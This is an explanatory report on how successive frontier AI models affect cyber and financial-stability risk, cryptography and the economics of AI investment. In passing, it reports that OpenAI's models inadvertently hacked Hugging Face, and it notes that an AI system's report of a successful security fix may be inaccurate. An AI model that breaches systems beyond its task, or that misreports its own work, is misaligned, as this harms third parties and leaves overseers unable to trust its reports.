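Banks that use different software may still depend on the same cloud company, so an attack on that company can stop many of them at once. Adrian and colleagues warn that monitoring of such dependencies is at an early stage and varies between countries, so firms and their supervisors may not know where the worst concentrations are.

Fear can do damage of its own, because customers who can't tell whether their bank is safe may withdraw money from a sound one. Convincing fake videos or messages could add to the confusion. Markets have also reacted to failures that involved no attacker. Adrian and colleagues cite two that spilled into core markets, a technical fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's TARGET system in February 2025. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings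 about AI and encryption rattled markets in December 2026, although officials saw no immediate threat.

Risk through the last channel grows as defenders adopt AI. If most banks check their code with the same model, any flaw the model misses will remain in all their systems. They can also lose the model on the same day, as Anthropic's customers did in June when the company switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A succession of models from several developers reduces both risks, because a bank can check its code with two models and still have one if it loses the other.

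In May 2026, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* named two things that still protected banks. Few people had access to such capable models, and specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly. The first had largely gone by the autumn, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. The evidence on the second is mixed. Obscure code is safer partly because few attackers understand it, and Adrian and colleagues report that advanced models can attack old or specialised code in languages that few human hackers know. But they also list AI's weaker performance against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor.

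Whether a break-in becomes a systemic event also depends on how far the intruder gets. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long attackers take to move from the first machine they control to others on the same network. The average fell by 65% in a year, to 29 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and AI may not explain all of the fall. But a bank that needs an hour to assemble its security team can't count on it to stop an intruder who moves in half an hour. Adrian and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on barriers inside the network that limit the "blast radius", the damage one breach can do.

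### Ten models with a small chance each

Suppose every new frontier model brings a 2% chance of a systemic incident, and that each model's chance is independent of the others. The 2% is invented, because nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. The chance of getting through one model safely is 98%, so the chance of getting through ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance of at least one incident is what remains:

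1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders repair enough after each model to halve the next model's chance. The first model brings a 2% chance, the second 1%, the third 0.5%, and so on. The total is about 4% after ten models and still about 4% after a hundred, because the later chances are so small.

Both calculations start from a 2% risk and differ only in whether they assume that repairs made after one model also protect against the next. If the risk halves with each model, the first model accounts for about half of the total. If it stays at 2%, the nine later models together add about eight times as much risk as the first.

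The result is very sensitive to this assumption, as two further invented cases show.

| Change in the chance from one model to the next | Chance from the tenth model alone | Chance of at least one incident in ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a quarter | 15% | 50% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 18% |
| Falls by a tenth | 0.8% | 12% |
| Halves | 0.004% | 4% |

The first row is plausible. A stronger model can exploit flaws that its predecessor could not, and defenders may have left those flaws unfixed because they seemed harmless.

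The cumulative risk also depends on whether the risks from different models are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the financial system is fragile, in which case each model has a 20% chance of causing an incident. Otherwise, the system is robust and no model can cause one. Before any model is released, each still has a 2% chance of causing an incident. But the chance of at least one incident across ten models is only about 9%, half what it would be if the risks were independent, because all the incidents would be concentrated in the fragile case. Each release without an incident would then be evidence that the system is robust, and so a reason to worry a little less about the next.

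Counting models is a crude measure, because developers can release a much stronger checkpoint under the same name. People can also keep using open-weight models they have downloaded after better ones come out, so a bank has to defend itself against attacks that use older capable models as well as new ones.

### How much time do defenders have?

Repairs can keep the risk down only if defenders finish enough of them in time. The most useful deadline is when open-weight models gain similar abilities, which in 2026 took about four to seven months.

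Assume, again with an invented number, that the share of systems still unrepaired halves every two months. After t months the share is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/2)

This gives 25% after four months and about 9% after seven, so almost two thirds fewer systems would be exposed at the long end of the range than at the short end.

Faster repairs help just as much as a longer lag. If the share of exposed systems halved every month, 6% would remain exposed after four months and less than 1% after seven, the same as if the lag had doubled. Defenders have little control over the lag, but they control how quickly they install updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised IT teams on 1 December to patch within hours and put less of their equipment on the open internet.

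The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every system will eventually be repaired. If 10% of systems are never repaired, the unrepaired share becomes 10% + 90% × 2^(−t/2). That leaves about 33% exposed after four months and 18% after seven. After two years the share would still be 10%, and further delay would barely reduce it.

Some owners have sensible reasons to leave a system unpatched. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that a patch that disables a controller at a water treatment works causes an outage, so operators put off patching (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*). Other owners lack the money or the staff. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes long-standing weaknesses in British organisations to "tech on the cheap". Banks in poorer countries often buy custom software from small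 vendors, and Adrian and colleagues warn that this can delay patches.

The 10% of systems that take longest to fix could carry much more than 10% of the systemic risk. A company can replace a laptop in a day, but it may keep a 30-year-old payment system because other systems depend on it. Isolating such a system from the rest of the network is more realistic than waiting for a repair.

New models also keep giving defenders more weaknesses to fix. Suppose a stronger model arrives every five months and exposes 100 new weaknesses each time, while defenders keep halving the backlog every two months. The backlog would eventually cycle between about 121 just after each new model arrives and about 21 just before the next, so defenders would never finish, even though they were repairing as fast as before.

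There is no head start when attackers exploit a flaw on or before the day it becomes public, which security researchers call a zero-day. Adrian and colleagues report that such cases have increased sharply in recent years, and that the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack has become much shorter. The curve above therefore describes flaws that friendly researchers find first better than it describes flaws in general.

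### Could the risk fall instead?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. A software company can scan a program before release, when outsiders can't yet attack it. A flaw the company removes then never needs a patch, so customers who install updates slowly aren't exposed to it. Better models also help defenders decide what to repair first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to Mythos Preview, reported that it combined several minor flaws into a serious attack, which showed them that those flaws were worth fixing.

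Epoch AI counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The number rated High or Critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to keep growing because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

These are counts of flaws that people found and recorded, and a recorded flaw may still be present on customers' machines. Part of the rise may come from the money that Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, spent on searching. For systemic risk, it makes little difference whether skill or money led to a flaw's discovery, provided that somebody fixes it. A bigger problem is that the organisations chosen are large companies with good security teams, so their experience may be a poor guide to what would happen at a regional bank or a water company.

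We also can't tell from the counts whether defenders are using up the supply of flaws. The counts would rise sharply if defenders were clearing out a limited number of old bugs, but also if there were so many bugs that every better model would find as many again. A fall in the number of serious flaws found per dollar of searching would be better evidence that the supply is limited. Mythos Preview found almost nothing new in curl, which gives some hope, but few programs have had as much attention.

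Defending with AI also takes more than access to a model. Adrian and colleagues stress that a firm needs good data and must connect the model to its own systems, which is easier for some firms than for others. Someone must also test the result. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, which sells security testing, told The IT Nerd that an AI system's report of a successful fix does not prove that the route of attack is gone.

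New models will probably reduce risk for some organisations and raise it for others. Large software and cloud companies are the most likely to repair their products quickly, and every bank that installs the updates benefits, which should reduce the risk from shared software. Organisations that can't install updates will still have their old flaws, which each new model makes easier to exploit.

### What harm has there been since GPT-5.5?

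According to Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, but its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. They were right, and this is good evidence against the prediction that such a model's release would lead to disaster within weeks. It is much weaker evidence against smaller risks, because even a release with a 20% chance of causing a systemic incident would cause none four times out of five.

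GPT-5.5 was also a weaker test than it seems. It was worse than the April version of Mythos Preview at building exploits, and its imperfect safeguards would still have slowed many attackers. Criminals also need time to work a new tool into their operations.

In July, OpenAI's own models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. No criminal had directed the models to attack the company, so a developer's mistake can also cause attacks, and a developer that tests a series of stronger models has more chances to make such a mistake.

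Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, but they also see more attacks than most organisations do.

British figures show no surge in serious cyberattacks so far. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between September 2025 and August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. The agency's previous review counted 204 such incidents, so the number of serious attacks appears to have fallen, unless the NCSC changed how it classifies them. Most successful attacks still used familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws and using stolen passwords. Among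 large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ordinary ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

The figures are a poor test of the newest models, because the period ended less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced and before GPT-6 Astra was released. They also don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. An attacker who writes a phishing email with a small free model leaves much the same traces as one who writes it by hand. The NCSC expects attacks to get worse, and considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028.

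A cyberattack can affect a whole economy without a frontier model. The 2025 attack on a single company, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, happened before Mythos Preview existed. It cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC said it contributed to Britain's growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. AI could make such attacks cheaper or let an attacker carry out several at once, but none of the incidents recorded here stopped payments or spread from bank to bank.

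### A later model can bring a different hazard

All the repair calculations assume that later models threaten the same things as earlier ones. In 2026 AI models also began to threaten cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. RSA, one widely used method, relies on it being hard to find the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to get a larger number. A quick way of finding them would let an attacker read data that RSA protects, even if every program involved were free of bugs.

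The first signs came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use.

The next findings did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Those standards use different mathematics,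 chosen to withstand quantum computers.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms currently in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, were both affected, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. However, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

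Months of patching after April did not prepare anyone for a weakness in a widely used algorithm. This is also the clearest case of a shared weakness, since banks with no supplier in common may still use the same mathematics. Some of the damage cannot be undone. In an advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to. If a bank changes its encryption in 2027, its new messages will be protected, but adversaries could still read any they copied in 2026.

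A new hazard can undo much of the benefit of repairs in the earlier calculation. Suppose the chance of an incident halves with each model, but the sixth model introduces a new hazard that returns the chance to 2%. The total chance over ten models rises from about 4% to about 7.5%. Each further reset would add nearly as much, so the number of different hazards could matter more than the number of models.

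The NSA reportedly responded by trying to slow the research down. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this work and to limit any further research to a small team that coordinates with it. VandeHei reported that the government had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so exactly what the agency asked for is still in dispute.

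There is a reasonable case for a pause. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A pause of a few months would leave fewer findings to leak and give banks more time to switch encryption methods. But the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies made the discovery independently, which supports her argument because a third developer could presumably do the same. A pause might still be worthwhile if it delayed publication and theft by more than it delayed repairs, but repairs need much less detail than attacks do, since a bank can replace RSA without knowing how to break it.

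In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems cryptography depends on. Anthropic's paper of 30 November was a reminder of that possibility because it described a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards, though the companies say the December findings are unrelated to that attack. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now means being able to change algorithms quickly, rather than trusting any one of them.

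Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Firms with older equipment may take much longer. If open-weight models catch up after their usual delay, some of those firms could still be using the old methods when anyone can download a model that can look for the same weaknesses.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

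Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example of such luck. Building one takes rare material and a large industrial effort that few groups besides governments can manage. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from sand, glass and metal in a microwave oven. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and governments can't watch everyone. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce abilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing individuals from causing mass harm and states get much better at cooperating.

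Bostrom counts an event as devastation only if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. A banking crisis would fall far short of that, so Mythos Preview was at most a grey ball in his urn. But the argument about repetition applies to smaller disasters too. Developers who release a long series of models are drawing repeatedly from an urn whose contents they don't know, and they can't recall a model once they have released its weights.

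A serious objection is that the colour of a ball isn't fixed, because the harm an invention does depends on which defences people have already invented. A model that breaks RSA would be catastrophic if the world had no other form of encryption, but much less harmful if it had already replaced RSA. On this view the draws are not independent, and a society can make later draws safer by developing defences first. This is the difference between the 18% and 4% results in the repeated-risk calculation.

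Bostrom accepts that the order of inventions matters and favours speeding up the protective ones. His urn metaphor is still a useful warning about cases where no defence exists or where it arrives too late. Cryptography supports both points. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, more than two years before the AI companies' disclosure, so the defence came first. But NIST had started looking for replacements for existing algorithms in 2016 because of quantum computers, and nobody had planned them as a defence against AI.

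## How do investors plan for stronger models?

An investor who expects powerful models to keep arriving shouldn't pay much for any one model's lead. Most past leads ended within about six months. Computing power, access to customers and security look like safer investments, because developers and users need them whichever model is ahead. In 2026 the largest technology companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power, but they are much less certain to earn that money back than stronger models are to arrive.

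### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month above its running costs. If a rival matches it after six months and the earnings stop, the developer has recovered $900 million and lost $100 million. It would have needed another 20 days in the lead to break even.

In practice some customers would stay, because switching takes work and the rival may not have enough chips to serve everyone. If the model still earned $30 million a month for a year after the rival matched it, it would bring in another $360 million, the same amount it would earn from 2.4 more months in the lead. That would turn the loss into a profit of $260 million.

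| Length of lead | Result if earnings stop at the match | Result with $30 million a month for another year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$550 million | −$190 million |
| 5 months | −$250 million | +$110 million |
| 6 months | −$100 million | +$260 million |
| 12 months | +$800 million | +$1,160 million |

With a five-month lead, like Mythos Preview's by the strict standard, the developer in this example makes money only if it keeps some customers after the lead ends. A company that has an established sales force or an app people already use every day therefore has an advantage that a rival's better model doesn't immediately remove.

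The developer also has to pay for its next model, and training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year. In its first year on sale, the model with a six-month lead would bring in $1.08 billion, while the developer might spend $3.5 billion on a successor. That would leave the developer $2.42 billion short that year, even though the first model eventually makes a profit. Outside investors have to cover the gap, and they will do so only while they expect the successor to earn much more. To recover its cost within six months, the successor would have to earn over $580 million a month.

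### What the largest companies are spending

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they can profit from other developers' models as well as their own. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.71 billion, and its operating income roughly tripled to $11.12 billion. This is good evidence of real demand for computing power.

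Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running commentary on the companies' accounts. They raised their full-year spending plans as the year went on.

| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
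| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft had cut its spending plan by $5 billion since July, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending could reach $1 trillion that year.

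The four companies are running short of spare cash to pay for it. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, was $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested 121% of the cash it generated in the third quarter. It also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A European Commission fine and a large inventory bill explain part of Alphabet's shortfall.

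Alphabet can't easily reverse course. Its quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). These include energy, leases and equipment, and equal more than five years of investment at the 2026 rate.

Other companies use partners' money. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the sites once they open in 2028 and 2029. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that developers increasingly finance data centres with forms of debt that hide the real risk. In the underlying study, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), this is an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or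 telecoms booms took.

Shareholders have reacted differently to companies' spending on AI. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose 26% but its costs rose 68%, cutting its operating margin from 40% to 20%. Legal settlements worth billions explain part of this (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). The shares still rose 5% (Euronews, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth*, 2026). A week later Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12%, taking over $500 billion off its value, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли*, 2026). Alphabet's revenue and operating profit had missed analysts' forecasts even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Microsoft produced much more cash than analysts expected, and *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending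 Fears* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes a widening divide between companies that can pay for their own data centres and those that need to raise money.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic earn

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion of annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) by July 2026, compared with about $30 billion for the leading AI developers at the end of 2025. Four economists at the US Federal Reserve found that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's output (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

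However, $100 billion is only about a seventh of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. The comparison is rough because these companies also earn money from AI through advertising and their own cloud customers, and a data centre should bring in revenue for many years. Revenue also doesn't show how much profit a developer makes. A developer that earns $10 billion from its models' answers and spends $9 billion on the chips that produce them has only $1 billion left for its next model.

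### How long does an AI chip stay useful?

Alphabet could make a profit of over $26 billion in a quarter while its cash ran short because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect it to be useful. This is called depreciation, and assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher. Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. On a $200 billion budget, that would be $130 billion of equipment and about $22 billion a year in depreciation, or about $43 billion a year if the equipment lasted only three years.

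The companies disagree about how long their servers and data centres will last. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual filing attribute this to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra cost that year at $1.4 billion. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years at the same time, according to Hudson Labs, a financial research company. Microsoft lengthened its data-centre lifespans in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

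Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) also reported the argument that AI hardware becomes worthless in about three years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' assumptions not unreasonable, and the physical evidence favours this view. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google kept one type of AI chip in service until nine years after its launch, and that fewer than 1% of newer chips in one large research cluster needed replacing each year.

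But a chip that still works may earn very little. Epoch AI estimated that AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. If rents follow the price of new chips, the owner of an old one has to charge about a third less every year. After three years, the chip earns about 30% of its original rent, and the first three years bring in about 77% of its six-year income. Depreciation in equal yearly amounts over six years would count only half of the cost in the first three, so profits would look too high early on and too low later. A shortage of computing power can keep rents up for a while. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) adds that even correct accounting wouldn't prove that the investment earns enough.

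### How the Sovereign AI fund invests

James Wise, whose remark about "many more powerful models" gave this view its name, chairs Sovereign AI, a state fund whose investments include security. The fund's *Request for Founders* invites applications from start-ups in five areas, including "Trust, Safety & Assurance". In that area, it wants companies that test AI systems for weaknesses and repair them, monitor AI agents in regulated industries, or turn research on understanding and verifying models into products. Wise explains there that building AI abilities is "only half the battle", because people also have to be able to use the models securely and predictably.

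The approach fits the "first of many" view well because a company that tests models can sell its services again each time a new one comes out, whoever developed it. The fund argues that Britain can gain influence by setting the conditions under which people trust models, without needing to build every one.

Another, less obvious weakness is that a security product can go out of date as fast as a model. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, for example, fell much sooner than the institute had expected. A start-up whose main product is a difficult test would face the same problem. Developers could also give security tools away, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The safest companies of this kind are probably those with something a new model can't easily replace, such as access to a hospital's systems or a regulator's approval.

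The fund's first deals showed only a limited commitment to security. In the launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, UK technology secretary Kendall (2026) named Callosum, which builds computing infrastructure, as the fund's first direct investment. The fund had also signed five "right of first refusal" deals, which let it invest before others when a company next raises money. Some were with defence and security companies, while others covered AI for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease and agents that learn from use. These deals suit a fast-moving field because the fund can wait to see whether a product survives the next model before paying for a stake. The fund also offers start-ups free time on Britain's largest supercomputers and visa decisions within one working day.

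### Banks, insurers and security companies

Banks can't sell their exposure to new models the way a shareholder can. JPMorganChase responded to Mythos Preview by joining Glasswing to search its own systems for vulnerabilities. A bank that expects more such models should budget for these searches every year. In June, the IMF's Kristalina Georgieva similarly told governments to recognise that "patching costs money", The Next Web reported.

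Shared software is the main difficulty for an insurer. Suppose an insurer covers 20 banks for $50 million each, and each bank has a 5% chance of an outage each month. The insurer's average payout is $50 million a month, whether or not the outages are linked. But if one flaw in a shared program causes all the outages, the insurer has a 5% chance of owing $1 billion in a single month, so it needs far more money in reserve. To limit this risk, it can cap the total it pays for one event, exclude attacks that hit many customers together, or require customers to install updates quickly.

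Year-long insurance policies are also harder to price when new models keep arriving. An insurer that sold one in January 2026 had to cover attacks made with Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, none of which had been announced at the time. Insurers that expect more models have reason to sell shorter policies or charge for the uncertainty.

Stronger models can increase demand for security companies' products by enabling more attacks, but AI can also do some of the work these companies sell. Palo Alto Networks reported faster penetration testing with AI. Such speedups help companies that sell software but hurt those that bill for their testers by the day. Investors therefore have more reason to bet on companies that can use each new model themselves than on the security industry as a whole.

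### What do bond markets believe?

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy, since a chip company can do well from a boom that leaves most people no richer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise.

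In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save. They buy fewer bonds, and yields rise. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save, so this fear should raise yields too. Greater uncertainty should lower yields, because people save more as a precaution.

The first version of the study used 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The revised version of July 2026 uses 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, the economists compared the release dates with random dates from the same years. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to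 expect general AI sooner.

There are several competing explanations for the result:

- **Lower expectations.** In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release reduced expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points.
- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off. Wealthy people also save more of their income, which increases demand for bonds.
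- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending, so good news about AI makes the US government more likely to repay its debts comfortably.

The effect seems too large for the first explanation. If the changes were permanent, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year, which is hard to believe during an investment boom.

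The third comes from the economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. On that estimate, the 0.09-point fall in yields they report for a 15-day window would require only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth. This is a more believable change, but the effect on yields depends on Congress not giving the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

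*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes all three explanations less certain. The study examined 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open-weight one, so the effect across all releases was close to zero. Investors may think open-weight models spread the gains more widely, or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the pattern in the revised study.

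The 30 releases also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the windows around them overlap. If each window runs for 30 trading days on either side of a release, the windows add up to about 1,800 trading days, more than twice as many as the period contained. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but that doesn't add data. The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors react to new models, but weak evidence about what investors expect from those models.

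If investors had fully expected a steady series of stronger models, a release on schedule should hardly have moved prices. Repeated price moves in the same direction suggest that AI progress kept surprising investors, as it did most forecasters.

Companies' own spending reflects more optimism. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reason that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. In their model, the investment planned through 2027 makes sense only if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. These plans seem to reflect what executives believe, which could be wrong.

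### What if the profits don't come?

On the same day in June that Georgieva predicted more models like Mythos, she warned that the AI boom could turn into a bust, a risk she called "low probability, very high impact." Both statements could be right, since investors can lose money on a technology that keeps getting better.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) estimates how much the American economy depends on the boom. It uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Companies imported most of the equipment, so much of the money went to foreign producers. Share prices also rose with the boom, which made people richer and more willing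 to spend and brought the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP.

If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That slowdown would be noticeable but far short of a recession. Falling AI share prices are a large risk for investors, because seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched.

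Furman's estimate is much milder than Georgieva's warning, but it leaves out most of what she fears. Furman says in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model handles the financial system poorly and tends to produce small effects. The model can't show a lender failing because a data-centre company stopped paying its debts, or other lenders refusing credit because they don't know who has made similar loans. The growing use of debt makes these omissions more serious. Furman's figures are therefore best read as the cost of a bust that doesn't spread to the banking system.

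### Why models can improve while investors lose

Competition can pass the benefits of better models to customers. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. If customers pay a fifth as much for each task, they have to buy five times as many tasks for a developer's revenue to stay level. A hospital or a law firm gains from the lower prices even if no developer makes a profit.

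Companies that own chips face a similar risk from efficiency gains. Meta expects to make its AI agent, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If better software provides most of that gain, people will have to use Muse about ten times as much to keep the same chips busy. Demand has grown fast enough so far, as Google Cloud's results show, but companies now ordering chips for 2028 are assuming it will continue to do so.

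An investor can also pay too much. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion because they expect it to make $50 billion a year. If its profits reach only $25 billion and investors still pay 20 times profits, the company is worth $500 billion. Those who invested at $1 trillion have lost half their money, even if the company went from no profit to $25 billion a year and released a stronger model every few months.

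Borrowers also face a timing risk. A data centre that would make money over ten years can still bankrupt its owner if the loan is due after three years and revenue arrives after five. Whoever buys it cheaply from the creditors can then rent its chips to the developers of the next models.

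## How do governments and financial supervisors plan for models that do not exist yet?

Financial supervisors have to cope with whatever AI model arrives, and they usually have no power over the company that makes it. In 2026 supervisors and governments prepared for future models by planning for several scenarios, making banks harder to disrupt, asking for early access to new models, writing rules that apply once a model crosses a set threshold, and collecting commitments from developers. They issued warnings quickly, but many of the changes they asked for were not due until after open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

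### Scenarios instead of forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to work out what would fail. Planners write several, trace how each would affect payments or lending, and look for measures that would help in most of them, so they don't have to know which one will happen.

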